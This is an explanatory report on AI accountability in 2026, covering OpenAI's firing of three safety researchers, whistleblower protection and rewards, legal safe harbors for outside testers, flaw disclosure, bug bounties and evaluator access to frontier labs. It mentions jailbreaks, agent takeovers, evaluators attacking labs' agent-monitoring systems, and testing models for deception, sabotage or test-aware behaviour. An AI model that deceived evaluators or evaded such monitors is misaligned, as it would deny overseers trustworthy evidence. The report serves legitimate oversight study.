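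OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company added that the three had mishandled information outside its established procedures and broken the trust its work depended on, according to a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

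OpenAI defended itself again on 9 October, after the researchers published a letter. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's claim that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also sent its staff a memo.

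Neither public statement identified the information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had a recent reason to worry about its secrets.

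The researchers' letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, answers the allegations one by one. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, maintain that they acted within the company's working norms and their own job descriptions:

- Korbak tried to follow the rules on working with outsiders as they stood, but OpenAI was still writing them during an investigation without precedent. In a separate post, Korbak said that OpenAI had given his communication with METR as the reason for firing him, and that talking to METR was his job.
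- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which includes being able to follow the reasoning they write out. Board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

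All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also mention rumours about a leaked board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

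The two accounts agree that Korbak and Balesni discussed their work with outsiders and that Wang opened an email not meant for her. They disagree about whether the rules allowed the discussions, whether anyone disclosed confidential information, and why OpenAI dismissed all three. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the policies were still changing. Dated copies of the policies would largely settle this, but OpenAI has not published them with its statements.

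It may be impossible to establish what the researchers told outsiders. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Many people use that setting for privacy, so it is weak evidence of a leak. The setting may also have erased messages that could have cleared the researchers.

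Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a rule about handling information while trying to make models safer, and a company can enforce a rule most strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. The best test would be to compare how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

Earlier disputes at OpenAI were similar. In 2024, the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. In early 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO reported that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues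 argue that almost nobody could prove that her dismissal was retaliation, and that this uncertainty discourages everyone who still works there. For the same reason, outsiders can't rule out the company's explanation.

### The House Democrats' letter

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to continue a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answer could provide some of the evidence needed for a comparison.

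Congressman Greg Casar had already struggled to get information from the company. In September, his office announced second letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, in which he called their unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning". OpenAI had answered an earlier letter on 31 August but, according to the lawmakers, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. Individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer by letter, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Democrats will control the House committees from January 2027.

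The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say in their defence that they shared nothing confidential and were doing their jobs. The difference matters legally because SB 53 protects certain reports to officials or inside the company, but not conversations with an outside safety group.

If the researchers are right, people who still work at OpenAI could lose their jobs for contacts that their managers had encouraged a month earlier. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help OpenAI show exactly what a dismissed employee had done wrong.

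### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and gave up equity in the company. On 8 September 2026, Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

Within three days of the warning, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Their ideas included a compulsory "kill switch", a pause on advanced AI and a special congressional committee. However, the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that extreme predictions usually undermine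 the credibility of the people who make them.

Coxon may have achieved his most concrete result in New York, where City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited AI whistleblowers to testify on 5 October. He agreed to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The hearing gave elected officials a chance to question the companies and their critics together.

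Public resignation has important weaknesses as evidence. Coxon described what AI developers believe about the future, which a regulator cannot check as it can a test result or an incident log. The OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring gave much less dramatic warnings, but they identified a fault that the company could have corrected. A person who resigns also stops seeing new evidence, and a nondisclosure agreement usually still limits what they can say about the evidence they have already seen.

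Resignation works better when the public can already see what the dispute is about. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI researcher quit over the company's plans to put ads in ChatGPT and explained in The New York Times why the ads might manipulate users. Readers could judge that argument without confidential documents.

### Contractors, data labellers and content moderators

The workers in these disputes were mostly well-paid employees with shares, professional reputations and access to journalists. AI companies also depend on people with none of these advantages. Data labellers rate a model's answers or mark examples for it to learn from or avoid. Content moderators read and watch abusive material so that companies can remove it or train software to detect it. These workers may be the first to see that a model gives dangerous advice or that users are asking it for help with abuse.

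Many AI workers are employed by outsourcing firms in poorer countries. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for an OpenAI safety filter. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, lost that job after helping to organise a union and later sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta.

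Even without a non-disparagement agreement, outsourced AI workers can have reasons to stay silent. An outsourcing firm can get rid of a worker without formally firing them, for example by letting a short contract expire or assigning them fewer tasks. The developer can also end its contract with the firm, so a whole team might lose their jobs because of one complaint. Workers who do want to report a danger to a regulator may find it hard to explain, because they may not know which model their work is for.

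American whistleblower laws give these workers little help because they often protect only a company's own employees. Wilson and colleagues want protection to cover contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns. OpenAI's supplier code might also help, because it requires the suppliers it covers to let staff report concerns without reprisal. The code would be more useful if workers could report a breach directly to the developer and keep their jobs during the investigation. The developer would still have to be willing to question a supplier whose work is cheap and necessary.

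### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

AI cases are too few and too disputed to show what usually happens to people who speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) instead examines cases from other industries, drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, using interviews and news reports to record up to 58 details.

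Some details were unclear, so many of the results are ranges. The lower figure counts unclear cases as "no" and the higher figure counts them as "yes".

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
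| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| First reported outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their final report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The retaliation figure is probably the least safe to apply to all whistleblowers, because retaliation helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation. If 5% of those 200 become well known, compared with 1% of the other 800, a list of famous whistleblowers will contain ten people who suffered retaliation and eight who did not. The retaliation rate on the list would be 56%, when the true rate was 20%. A list of famous cases could also understate the rate if employers silenced some people so effectively that nobody heard of them.

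Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample has this bias towards famous cases and includes only people who succeeded in exposing something. With 30 cases, chance could also move a result by nearly 18 percentage points in either direction. The study is better evidence that retaliation is a serious danger than that most people who speak up face it.

The finding on motives is somewhat more robust. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared their accounts with other people's and with the incentives they faced. An earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could win a share of the money the government recovered, also found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. But at least a third of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied also had a grudge. An accusation may therefore be true even if the company is right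 that the accuser is resentful.

A similar shift from internal to external reporting happened at OpenAI, where two employees first emailed executives and their warning later reached The New York Times. At least 40% of the 30 whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 43% had feared retaliation. At least 47% had faced social pressure, which may be strong in AI because many researchers know one another. Better legal protection would do little to reduce the doubt that anyone will act, so a government office that receives reports also needs enough staff to investigate them.

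A worker who files a retaliation complaint can wait years for an answer. John Barnett, one of the 30, reported safety problems at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. According to Wilson and colleagues, the federal investigation of his retaliation complaint took nearly four years, and another three years passed before he testified. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

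### Whether a share of the fine would be enough

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers, as the SEC does. When a whistleblower's information leads to a large penalty, the SEC pays them 10–30% of the money it collects. Menin has proposed a similar program for New York City, which would give whistleblowers part of the fines recovered from AI companies.

With a fine of $1 million, a whistleblower would receive between $100,000 and $300,000, only 5–15% of the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked. To match that amount, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million if the whistleblower received 30% of it, or $20 million at 10%. Raising the percentage would not be enough, since even the entire $1 million would cover only about half. Beri and Baker also warn that a reward must be smaller than the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together and split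 the profit.

The reward is also uncertain, while the harm to the worker may be immediate. If a worker thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a report will lead to a $1 million fine, the expected reward is only $25,000 to $75,000. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. These figures don't give a true success rate, because many of the tips were unhelpful and awards often relate to earlier years, but they are still a reason not to count on a reward.

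The comparison with Kokotajlo's equity overstates what some employees would lose by reporting. OpenAI no longer threatens to cancel vested equity, so a worker dismissed there would mainly lose future pay and unvested shares. A worker who reports anonymously and keeps the job might lose nothing. A labeller paid $2 an hour earns about $4,000 for 2,000 hours a year, so the smallest reward in the example would equal 25 years' pay. A reward scheme could therefore help outsourced workers most, if it accepted their reports and protected their identities.

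Paying for information could encourage false reports. Beri and Baker reply that these do little harm if officials can reliably reject them, but that requires trained staff, and critics say the SEC's office has too few. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether money weakens people's moral motives. In the 30 cases, only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker suggest that AI rewards should exceed the SEC's percentages unless fines are very large. The calculation supports larger fines more than larger percentages. A worker who reports a danger that breaks no law will get no reward, because there will be no fine to share.

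## Independent researchers who find and report flaws

Independent researchers don't risk losing a job at the company and haven't signed an exit agreement with it. They don't need an invitation, so they can examine companies that would never agree to an audit. But they see a system only from outside, usually through an account the company can close, and the company may sue them if it dislikes their findings.

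### What outsiders can learn by querying a system

Repeated queries can reveal a pattern that no single user could see. If a researcher could send the hypothetical supermarket chain's hiring tool 1,000 invented applications from each age group, the tool's gap of 12 percentage points in interview rates should show up in the results. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two points, so the result would be hard to dismiss, and the researcher would not need the company's records or code. Few employers would let an outsider do this, so the method works best on products that anyone can use, such as chatbots and image generators.

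Queries are much less useful for finding out why a system fails. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that when a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether a separate filter blocked it, the model declined or the website cut the answer short. The company may also change the model between two tests. Researchers often want the probabilities behind each answer, the model as it was before safety training and a copy that stays the same, but developers of closed systems rarely provide these. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company uses only internally, or find out how many users have encountered a particular flaw.

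### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known uninvited audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. It first examined two standard collections of test photographs, using dermatologists' scale of skin types. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other. If women were half of the remaining 13.8% in the second collection, a program that misclassified 30% of those women would lose only about two percentage points of overall accuracy. A company could therefore get a good score without noticing the problem.

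Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of members of parliament in African and European countries. They used it to test programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, and counted errors separately for each combination of skin type and gender. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

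All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and found that overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. IBM's error rate for this group fell from 34.7% to 17.0%, and Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%.

"Actionable Auditing" also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not. Amazon's program misclassified the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, although their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%. Both companies could have read the 2018 results and checked their own products. They did much worse than the companies named in the first audit, which suggests that being named does more to make a company fix a problem than knowing about it.

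However, the comparison of the five companies was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2018, so they may have improved too. The three named companies also knew what kind of photographs a repeat test would use, so some of their improvement may not carry over to other faces.

### Counting Grok's images

A more recent audit, carried out early in 2026 by the campaigning non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, studied the images being produced for users by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the non-profit's *We will not be silenced* (2026), Grok generated three million sexualised images in 11 days. Of these, 23,000 depicted children, an average of about one every 41 seconds.

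The audit gives a sense of scale that a laboratory test could not. A researcher who asked Grok for 1,000 such images would learn how often it complied, but not how often real users asked. The audit's count doesn't show how often Grok complied, because only xAI knows how many requests Grok refused. Both kinds of evidence would help show whether a later change to the safeguards had worked.

### Account bans, hacking law and copyright law

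Many safety tests break the rules of the product being tested. In 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others forbade much of this work, including "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. It gave Southen, who co-wrote the safe harbor paper, no warning or explanation. Replacing accounts can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and a company can also block a researcher's credit card and email address.

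The risk affects what researchers study and how they share their findings. According to the 2024 paper, some pick milder problems than the ones that worry them most, and others share sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's writers and their colleagues, all of whom had decided to do the research anyway, so it leaves out people whom the risk had deterred altogether.

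Two American laws add to researchers' legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and a developer might argue that a test it has forbidden is unauthorised use. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted material. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023, and two months later OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

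The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy does not stop companies from suing. It also may not cover all AI research, according to a lawyer quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The lawyer works at HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws. A researcher who shows that a chatbot gives racist advice, for example, has not necessarily found a security flaw.

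Researchers who use AI agents for their tests face a further uncertainty. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the hacking law. According to Techdirt's *9th circuit* page, the hard part is deciding which person. A researcher whose agent strays into a forbidden system probably cannot blame the agent.

### X's lawsuit and the threat of deportation

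In July 2023, Elon Musk's social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, accusing it of breaking the site's terms of service by "scraping", or automatically collecting, posts for its research. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. The judge said the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

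X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case in late September 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The case concerns social media posts, but AI companies can bring the same kind of contract claim against researchers. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that companies should not use such claims to punish criticism. A clear ruling from the Ninth Circuit would be especially useful because the court covers California, where most leading American developers are based.

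Researchers who keep winning in court still have to pay lawyers for years. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit. A win in one country may not stop a lawsuit in another. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked X from suing Media Matters, an American watchdog, in Ireland over a critical article. Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, reports that the court thought Media Matters had waited too long to ask for the case to move to California.

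Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, also faces possible detention and deportation because the US Secretary of State declared him deportable over his lobbying and advocacy. On 8 September 2026, a federal judge dismissed Ahmed's lawsuit against the government, concluding that an appeal ruling had left the court without jurisdiction. According to the Center, the judge added that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action". An AI company's promises cannot protect a foreign researcher from this kind of retaliation.

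### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Companies can remove many of the other risks themselves. In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two promises to people who test released systems in good faith.

The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, give up claims under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would state that the research was done in good faith. The company could not protect anyone from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

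The second, a technical safe harbor, deals with account bans. A company could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. It could also offer a transparent appeal after a suspension and restore accounts that it should not have closed. It would promise not to block research for fear that the results might hurt its interests. The technical safe harbor matters because a company can end a project by closing an account, without going to court.

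In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had opened to them, avoid disrupting services or destroying data, and report flaws promptly. If a test exposed someone's private information, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also have to keep the details of any flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The most important condition is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves. A promise of protection on those terms gives a critic little security, since the company could withdraw it after seeing the results.

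### Which companies have adopted them

OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although it remained unclear which work that covered. Google, Anthropic and Meta also had bug bounties or legal protections, but these mostly concerned traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

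HackerOne (2026) has since published a standard promise for its customers to adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers against claims by others. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers can check before they start. The announcement names Anthropic and Goldman Sachs as HackerOne customers, but that does not mean they have adopted the promise.

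Developers have been slower to offer the technical safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement does not mention any right of appeal for researchers whose accounts a company has closed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that safe harbors cover both lawsuits and suspensions, and notes that developers could promise this by contract without waiting for legislation. Developers have little excuse for delaying an appeals process, which requires staff time but no new technology.

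### Reporting one flaw to several developers

A researcher who has safely found a flaw must still get the report to the right people. In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for a better way for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build on that work with an open-source reporting form. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

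The existing reporting systems have little in common. Their forms have between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Many researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

Suppose a researcher finds that chatbots from three developers recommend dangerous doses of a common medicine to parents who write in Swahili. Under coordinated disclosure, the case would proceed as follows:

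1. **Report.** The researcher fills in one form. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Only six fields are compulsory, but the researcher can add details such as the model's version, the app or website used and the country.
2. **Intake.** The answers determine which further questions appear and suggest where to send the report. Here the form would treat the flaw as a hazard, since nobody has yet come to harm.
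3. **Forwarding.** The researcher chooses the recipients, and the software sends the same report to all three developers and, if the researcher wishes, to an incident database.
4. **Fix.** Each developer tries to reproduce the bad advice, corrects it and tests the result.
5. **Publication.** When the agreed period ends, the researcher publishes the finding.

The FLARE-AI software handles the first three steps, and the last two depend on the developers and the researcher. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes another way to forward reports, in which a central office labels each report and developers subscribe to the labels for their own models. This would help researchers who don't know whom to contact, but someone would still have to work out which other models have the flaw.

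Reports about child sexual abuse material must be handled separately because possessing the evidence can itself be illegal. The form therefore directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material. Most of the systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed give no guidance on this, which is a serious omission now that image generators can produce such material in large quantities.

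Sending a report to more people increases the chance of a leak. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by letting researchers create and download a report without storing it on a central server. Its designers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, but it would save researchers from filling in several forms about the same flaw.

### Flaws with no clean fix

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where a programmer can often find the faulty line of code, correct it and confirm that the fault is gone. Most language model failures can't be traced to a faulty line of code. The model's answers also vary between attempts, and the developer usually has to retrain it or add a filter, which may only make the failure rarer.

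Suppose the three chatbots gave the dangerous dose half the time, and one developer reduces this to 2%. If 50,000 parents ask, about 1,000 will still get dangerous advice. A researcher who repeats the question 100 times has about a 13% chance of seeing no failures and wrongly concluding that the problem is gone. The researcher's report should therefore give a failure rate, and the developer should publish the new rate after the repair.

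Some developers accept that certain flaws will remain. Google has written that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible", and OpenAI has excluded some problems from its rewards because it cannot fix them directly (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). If the 90 days end without a fix, publishing everything may help attackers, but publishing nothing leaves users trusting a product with a known fault. The sensible compromise is to publish the flaw's effect, the affected models and the failure rate, but withhold the method if it would help someone cause serious harm.

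### What bug bounties pay for

Many companies offer "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 40% offered them, while 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw. Only 18% had policies that mentioned AI-specific problems. Those companies were more willing to accept reports about theft of data or models than about the output their models give users.

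| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies that accept it | Mentions that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Theft of the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False answers presented as fact | 1 | 6 |

These exclusions are understandable, because a false answer may be impossible to reproduce and a company that paid for each one could face an unlimited bill. But most of the public incidents in the study involved harmful content, so the rewards give researchers the least reason to look for the problems the public encounters most often. A company can still accept reports it won't pay for, and some, including Google, run separate channels for them.

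OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty in March, which covers harmful actions by its agents and attacks that take over someone else's agent. Its older security program had by then rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new program requires an agent takeover to work at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but a takeover that works one time in ten could still harm 100,000 people if attackers tried it on a million.

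General jailbreaks remain outside the program. OpenAI instead runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as models helping with biological weapons, and requires people accepted into its biology program to sign a nondisclosure agreement. It is reasonable to keep the details of such a flaw secret. But if the agreement also covered the flaw's existence, the public would have to rely on the company's own account, much as it does when evaluators gain access by contract.

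### The right to platform data in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data that US law lets companies withhold. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children. A wider group, including researchers at non-profits, can obtain data that is already public on the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure.

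The procedure for requesting internal data did not start until October 2025. That month, the European Commission said that, in its preliminary view, Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from scraping. In California, X was relying on similar terms to sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

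Article 40's main limitation for AI is that it covers large platforms and search engines, not AI developers as such. It can help researchers study what a chatbot posts on a large social network, but it does not give them a general right to see a developer's test results, training data or users' private conversations with its chatbot. A similar right to data from the largest AI developers could let researchers calculate how often a flaw affects real users, which they cannot learn by querying the system. It would need stricter privacy rules, because people tell chatbots things they would not post in public.

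### Whether protection shelters attackers

The proposed safe harbors would protect people based on their conduct, so an attacker could not qualify just by claiming to be a researcher. This addresses an objection that companies might raise. Someone who steals data, disrupts a service or threatens to publish a flaw unless the company pays would lose the protection. HackerOne gives extortion as an example of research that is not in good faith. Researchers would have to show that they followed the rules, and a court could examine the evidence afterwards.

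The legal safe harbor adds little risk. Terms of service are unlikely to deter a criminal who plans to misuse a model, and the company could still sue anyone who broke the safe harbor's conditions. The threat of a lawsuit most deters people who are identifiable, have an employer and intend to publish.

The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor. If someone posing as a researcher gets real help with a biological weapon, a review a month later cannot undo it. For dangers like this, companies have good reason to approve researchers before they start. Under the 2024 proposal, a university could approve them instead and would be responsible for any misuse. The company could trace each test to the university that approved it. This protects critics only if the company cannot choose the universities alone. Testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice or the wrong dose of medicine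 would not give an attacker anything dangerous, so requiring advance approval would only add delay. For those tests, a prompt appeal after a mistaken ban would be enough.

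## Evaluators and auditors given access by companies or by law

Unlike independent researchers, a few organisations can test unreleased models, read internal documents and question staff, because a company has given them access. In return, the company usually has some control over what they study and publish. Compulsory audits could remove part of that control, but no US law will require frontier developers to be audited until 2028.

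### What an evaluator can learn at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the main argument for deeper access. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. "White-box" access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers material beyond the model itself, such as its training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

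| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The same answers as any customer | How often does the product give dangerous advice? | Whether the model refused or a filter stopped it |
| Version without safeguards | The model without filters or training to refuse | What could it do for someone who got around the safeguards? | Whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test |
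| Internals | Weights, internal calculations and the model's written reasoning | Why did it give this answer, and was it hiding anything? | How the company uses and monitors it |
| Staff and documents | Internal tests, logs, plans and interviews | Did the company follow its safety framework and act on warnings? | Anything that nobody recorded or mentions |

Suppose a filter catches 99% of a model's instructions for making a nerve agent. An evaluator who sends 100 requests through the public interface has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. With the filter removed, the evaluator would see 100, which is the relevant figure if someone steals the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter. The evaluator would have to talk to the company's security staff to find out whether the company would notice the theft.

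Casper and colleagues explain that black-box testers have to look for failures largely by trial and error. Testers with access to a model's internals can calculate which inputs are likely to make it fail, or retrain it to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Companies can object that the weights might leak. Casper and colleagues reply that evaluators could work on the company's premises, or run calculations on the weights without downloading them, under legal duties like those of financial auditors.

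Developers have since accepted part of this argument. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning those models wrote before acting. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release versions, according to Apollo's *Scheming research* page. The 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited check of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

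Access to staff and internal systems is arguably more useful for accountability than access to weights, because it can reveal what a company knew and how well it protected itself. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which evaluators attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities. A customer could not have run these tests because the monitoring systems are not part of any product.

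### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit, would have access close to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

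Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses money from AI companies and from frontier developers' employees, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can remove information from them in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

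Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair about daily contact with staff but misleading about power, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot make them leave. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR, so METR's position depends on its agreement with the company and on the embarrassment that ending the agreement would cause.

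Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. One of them is Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Under pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund, so no single client could punish an evaluator for an unfavorable report. Banking also has a precedent for this in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator that runs on compulsory fees from the banks it supervises.

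METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

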